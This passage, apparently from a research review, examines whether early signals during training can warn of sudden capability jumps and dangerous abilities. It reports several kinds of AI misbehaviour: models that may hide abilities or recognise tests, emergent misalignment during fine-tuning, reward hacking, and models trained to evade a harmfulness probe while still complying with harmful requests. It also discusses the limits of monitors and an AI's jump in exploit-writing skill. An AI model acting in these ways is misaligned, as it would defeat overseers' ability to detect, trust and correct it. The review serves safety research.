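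The clearest jumps in accuracy come from a toy model, not a language model. The model is a network of 800 points, each linked to 40 others. Each question is a point, and its answer is another point. A random walk from the question succeeds if it reaches the answer within 20 steps, and reinforcement strengthens the links on successful walks. When 128 questions share the network, accuracy on many individual questions stays low and then jumps.

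As each question's accuracy jumps, the variance of its path lengths peaks. Hu and colleagues compare this with the large fluctuations of a physical system at a critical point. A simple mixture would also produce it, as their own explanation suggests. Suppose that failed walks use all 20 steps and that a newly found route takes 6. If a share q of walks follows the new route, the variance is

q(1 − q) × 14².

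The variance is 9.3 when q is 5 per cent, 49 when it is 50 per cent, and 9.3 again at 95 per cent. It peaks when accuracy is halfway up, and by the time it reaches half its peak, accuracy is already 15 per cent. In this case the variance reflects the jump but can't be used to predict it, whereas critical slowing down should increase fluctuations before the change.

Accuracy on individual problems rose more smoothly in the 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of distinct solution paths, by analogy with small physical systems, whose transitions are also blurred. This is possible, but gradual learning would produce the same smooth rise. Accuracy on some problems also fell after the model had started to solve them.

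A coarser signal, the length of the model's correct solutions, did prove useful. These solutions first became shorter and then longer, and they began to lengthen at about the time the model's rapid improvement slowed. Hu and colleagues paused reinforcement learning near this point, around step 100, and briefly trained the model on correct solutions to hard problems. By step 1,800, it solved 85.3 per cent of a sample of training problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 81.9 per cent without the pause.

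They report that the same treatment harmed performance instead when applied at step 400, which would suggest that the stage of training matters. However, the appendix lists different treatments. The helpful one used 3,933 solutions, while the harmful one used 798 and a higher learning rate. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

### Losing track of the world under load

A trained agent can also lose an accurate picture of its surroundings while it works. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave language models tasks such as moving objects between rooms and containers. They varied how many things an agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so any sudden change occurred between tasks of different difficulty, not during training.

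On the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with a state size of 5. At 10, its success depended on the number of conditions, and at 20 or more it always failed. GPT-4o mini handled somewhat larger states before failing in the same way. Both are small models from 2024 and 2025, so these limits are weak evidence about current systems.

Song and Cai argue that the steep drop points to a limit on how much the agent can track, because accumulating errors should cause a gradual decline. But accumulating errors can also cause a steep drop. If all 40 steps of a task must be right, a fall in reliability from 99 to 95 per cent per step cuts success from 67 to 13 per cent. Their choice of task also weakens the argument. They used it for their main tests partly because success in a pilot had fallen by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings.

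After every action, the agent updates a written description of the world, which the researchers compare with the true state. They count the description as having failed at the first step where its average agreement with the true state over a short window falls below one half, and behaviour as having failed at the first invalid action. Across three kinds of task and both models, the description failed first in 71 to 78 per cent of the collapsed runs they analysed, with a median lead of two steps. Behaviour failed first in at most 3 per cent.

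This is a real lead, measured within single runs, and two steps could be enough to halt an agent before it does something invalid. But the figures cover only runs that collapsed, so they give no false-alarm rate. The description that the agent writes for itself may also differ from what its activations encode. And Song and Cai needed a simulator that provided the true state at every step to compute the signal, which an agent working in an office or on the open internet would not have.

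## Whether these signals could warn of dangerous capabilities

Nearly all the early signals described so far concern harmless abilities, such as copying a name or adding two numbers. Developers of large models worry more about hacking, biological weapons and deception. A warning about those would be useful only if the developer could act on it during the training run, which is very expensive and usually happens only once.

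### The case for watching training

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares studying finished models to an autopsy, which finds the cause of death too late to help. Developers who follow a network through training might spot the first signs of an unsafe ability and change the training before the ability forms. Kendiukhov also hopes that researchers will find pretraining-loss thresholds for classes of abilities, such as strategic planning.

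Another argument for internal signals is that tests of behaviour can fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as limitations that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes. A model that hides an ability during a test might still reveal it in its activations.

A useful lead does exist in some cases. Barez and colleagues cite language models in which circuits for recalling facts form before the models learn the facts, and others in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure form before grammatical ability takes off. They also set out what a developer would do with such a lead:

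1. Monitor a chosen quantity at checkpoints.
2. Define its acceptable range in advance, along with the response if it leaves that range.
3. Intervene, for example by changing the data or by going back to an earlier checkpoint.
4. Test again, to make sure the ability is gone and doesn't return with further training.

No published system runs this whole loop at scale, though researchers have tried out individual steps.

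For the first step, Howe comes closest to a real forecast. If the precursor passes its threshold at step t, Howe's rule predicts that the ability will appear between steps 1.11t and 1.36t, so a precursor that passes at step 500,000 implies a range of 555,000 to 680,000. Howe fixed this rule before training five networks at a new learning rate, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in all five. An earlier rule, which predicted a delay of a fixed number of steps, was right for 10 of 10 networks in one new setting and 9 of 10 in another. But these were two-layer networks learning to copy, an ability whose precursor other researchers had already found.

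The third step works best if the warning comes before training starts. One team removed texts about biological hazards from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. According to Barez and colleagues, the models did not acquire the knowledge, and it was hard to add later by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). A developer who gets an alarm late in a run has already trained the model on such texts and would have to return to an earlier point in training.

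The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that experts disagree about how hard it is to predict jumps in ability, and that researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make this easier.

### Fifty false alarms in one run

Suppose a developer has 50 probes, one for each worrying ability, and runs them all at 1,000 checkpoints. Each probe wrongly reports its ability 0.1 per cent of the time. Over the whole run, the developer should expect

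50 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 50 false alarms,

or one every 20 checkpoints. If the model really gains two of the abilities and the probes catch both, only 2 of about 52 alarms are genuine.

Whether a developer can tolerate this depends on how they respond to each alarm. Halting a large run 50 times would be unacceptable, but 50 extra rounds of testing might be manageable. Barez and colleagues describe forecasting whether a model will memorize a particular text, a case that favours a sensitive alarm. A missed warning means training a full model that leaks the text, while a false one wastes only a trial run that takes little compute. During a large run, however, a false alarm can leave thousands of processors idle.

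A run provides 50,000 probe readings, so keeping the chance of any false alarm in a run to 5 per cent would require a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per reading. Showing that a probe is this reliable would take about 3.7 million readings without a false alarm, by the same calculation that gave a lower bound of 69 per cent for ten successes in ten runs. The developer would therefore need 74 control runs. This estimate is optimistic because it treats neighbouring checkpoints as independent.

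The same problem makes waiting for two alarms in a row less effective. If errors were independent, waiting would cut the expected number of false alarms from 50 to 0.05. But the parameters change little between checkpoints, so a false reading may well persist. If it has a 50% chance of recurring at the next checkpoint, about 25 false double alarms would remain.

Combining two signals that fail for different reasons can work better. For the second artificial language, the precursor alone fired on every blocked run. Howe also tested an alarm that requires both the precursor and the first signs of copying in the network's output at the same checkpoint. This combined alarm fired on none of the ten blocked runs, and its median lead in ten normal runs was 1,900 steps. Because only ten blocked runs were tested, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 31 per cent.

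Howe considers a collection of such blocked runs the most practical option for large developers. These developers normally train their largest model once, with no comparison run that lacks the ability, so they would have to measure the false alarm rate on smaller models and hope that it holds for the largest one.

### Abilities that nobody thought to look for

To train a probe, someone must specify the ability beforehand and collect labelled examples. A simple program can supply the labels for Othello boards and Manhattan streets, but not for strategic deception. A developer would need examples from a model known to deceive, and a model deliberately trained to deceive may represent deception differently from one that learned it on its own.

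Some signals need no labels. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) mentions one, Hennick and Corlouer's spectral heat capacity, which measures how strongly the losses on a fixed set of examples move together over recent training steps. A new skill usually affects many examples, so their losses may start to fluctuate together before the model can use the skill.

To compute it, one takes the covariance matrix of the losses and calculates the variance of its eigenvalues. Suppose there are 100 examples, each with a loss that fluctuates with a variance of 1. If the losses are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the heat capacity is 0. If 20 of them move in perfect unison, one eigenvalue becomes 20, 19 become 0 and the other 80 stay at 1. The heat capacity is then

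(19² + 19 × 1²) / 100 = 3.8,

although no single loss fluctuates more than before.

However, someone still has to choose the examples. If only 2 of the 100 require the new skill, the heat capacity reaches just 0.02, and if none do, it stays at 0. A developer who never thought of an ability could therefore miss it with this method too. Howe also points out that Hennick and Corlouer report neither lead times nor false-alarm rates. The local learning coefficient doesn't depend on a chosen set of test examples in this way, but a change in it doesn't show what the model is learning.

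Even with the right labels, a probe can signal a capability far too early. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each, on four families of simple tasks. Xun scored both the probes and the models' own answers on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.99 in every model from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. The largest model's answers started at 0.524 and rose above 0.9 only at the last checkpoint, step 143,000. The one-billion-parameter model's answers levelled off near 0.71. An alarm based on these probes would have fired at step 1,000 for every model, without indicating when the model's answers would improve or whether they would improve much.

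Xun also tried to change the models' answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this had no more effect than adding random directions of the same size. Xun deliberately used the simplest kind of edit, and edits based on probes do work in Othello-GPT. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a direction that reveals an ability can also be used to switch it off.

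The reverse problem is an ability that a model has but doesn't show. A harmful answer that comes up once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000. Barez and colleagues describe a statistical method that doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers estimate how probable a harmful answer is for each query in a small sample, and track how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. By extrapolating this trend, they have estimated the risk for up to 1,000 times more queries. The method forecasts how a finished model will behave in wide use, so it doesn't show when the ability arose.

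### Forecasting by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to forecast abilities that current models lack. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that with more fine-tuning data it appears in even weaker ones.

They describe a model's accuracy on a task as

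accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss and B is roughly the score from guessing. Accuracy stays at B until the loss falls below E, then rises in a straight line with slope A. Fine-tuning on D examples raises E according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fit k, α and C to fine-tuned checkpoints of a small model. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

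For example, with invented values of k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.7 (and natural logarithms), the formula gives:

| Examples | Loss at which the ability appears |
|---|---|
| 1,000, by fine-tuning | 2.39 |
| 100, by fine-tuning | 2.16 |
| 5, in the prompt | 1.86 |

A model with a loss of 2.0 would fail the task when prompted but do better than guessing after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Its developer could predict that prompting would start to work at a loss of 1.86.

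Snell and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, exam questions, common-sense questions and judgments of grammar. They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. All four forecasts came within 0.1 of the true loss.

Snell and colleagues then left out later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked. For the exam questions and the mathematics problems, it worked using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed for the ability to appear. For the other two tasks, it needed models trained with about half. Howe's precursor passed its threshold 84 per cent of the way to the ability. These figures aren't directly comparable, because Snell and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but forecasting by fine-tuning seems to give much earlier warning.

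These leads are somewhat overstated, because they are measured from the earliest successful forecast. On the mathematics problems, a later forecast failed before the next one succeeded, and a developer would not have known which to trust. A margin of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. For APPS, a hard set of programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check the forecast. If loss falls steadily with the logarithm of size, an error of 0.1 at this scale means a model almost three times too large or too small.

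The method also assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities, but models that differ only in their random seed can have nearly equal losses and very different abilities. Snell and colleagues warn that the forecasts may fail for models with other designs or training methods, and for agents that must combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or reveals an ability that was already there. The ability matters for safety in either case, because anyone who can fine-tune the model can get it.

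A developer still has to specify which ability to forecast, but the smallest useful training sets often had only a few hundred examples, and collecting that many is feasible for tasks such as exploiting software flaws. The forecast requires training models to be better at the dangerous task, so the developer would have to keep those models secure.

Better forecasts may also speed up the arrival of the abilities they are meant to warn about. Snell and colleagues propose using their forecasts to choose training data. They compared two versions of the same model family trained on different data, and correctly predicted from the small models which version would first do better than guessing on the exam questions. A developer can therefore pick the better data without training a large model on each set. This objection applies most to the forecasts that give the longest notice, because a warning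 that comes when most of the training is done offers little help in designing the next model.

### Models that turn harmful during fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, a language model trained further on a narrow set of examples becomes harmful much more broadly. Of the sudden changes researchers have studied, this is the closest to a dangerous one. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* summarizes experiments with rank-1 LoRA, a fine-tuning method that tightly restricts how the parameters can change. Models from several families and of several sizes learned a direction for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps.

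The same paper reports a possible warning sign from Arnold and Lörch, who found that the size of the gradient peaked substantially before behaviour changed. Confirming the peak would use up some of that lead time, as with the LLC's peak during grokking. Harmless fine-tuning may well produce such peaks too, which would cause false alarms. Another alarm, from *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, had a median lead time of zero.

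Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which avoid some of the labelling problem. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and researchers can derive it automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along this direction. Researchers can also use the vector to find training examples that would produce the trait before fine-tuning begins, and to limit how far the trait develops during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues regard this as an example of each step of their loop, though only for fine-tuning. The developer must still think of the trait, and a strong correlation doesn't guarantee that the movement can be detected before the model's character changes.

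They also report a forecast of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what people want. The forecast uses measures taken at successive checkpoints of training on human feedback, such as the reward model's uncertainty and the variety of the outputs. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it ranks the first as riskier 82 per cent of the time. An alarm based on a forecast this accurate might catch 78 per cent of the bad cases and go off in 30 per cent of the others. If one case in ten is bad, about 8 out of every 35 alarms would be genuine. That may be good enough to decide where to look more closely, but not to stop a run.

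Acting on a signal can also make it useless. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to stop a probe from detecting harmfulness. When they kept the probe fixed, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests, and new probes could still detect the harmfulness. When they kept updating the probe during training, the models became less harmful and more honest, and probes continued to work. But the models often responded to harmful requests with empty answers or placeholder text instead of clear refusals. If a signal disappears after a developer intervenes, that therefore doesn't prove the intervention worked, and the developer needs a test that wasn't used in the intervention.

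### A jump in hacking skill

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software. One of the main reasons for the limit was the model's skill at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call this skill a step-change over earlier models. In internal testing, they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into building blocks and combine these into complete attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, in a field that was already advancing quickly.

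Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. The version released in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whose hacking skill was very close to that of GPT-5.5. The later version was much stronger, so anyone relying on tests of the early checkpoint would have badly underestimated the model Anthropic later released. This example shows why assurances based on a half-trained model are worth little. Comparing two versions can't show whether the skill rose suddenly or steadily between them, so the example is not evidence of a phase transition.

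The tests also hid part of the gain. Scores on many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to the maximum, and the gap between the models became clear only with newer, harder tests. An alarm that depends on test scores can miss a gain for the same reason.

The evidence is less clear for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Across 21 organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the rise may reflect more searching. The company AISLE says some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and gave four false positives. Earlier models may therefore have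 had much of this ability already, and the change may have been that people spent more on using it, which no measurement of a training run could have predicted.

Anthropic says internal testing revealed the danger, so the warning came from tests of behaviour. These tests caught the danger in time to limit the release, but only after the model had acquired the skill.

### What outside reviewers found

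Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic also describes monitoring during training and evaluations, and a review before it uses a model internally. The company had updated two of its danger thresholds since its previous risk report, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

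Even a threshold for finished models can be hard to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR had access to a private version of the report and extensive other data. If evaluators with that much information can't be sure whether a finished model has crossed a threshold, it will be harder still to check whether an internal signal correctly predicted the crossing.

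METR had also examined the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. A sudden gain in ability could therefore remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods might not detect any resulting increase in risk.
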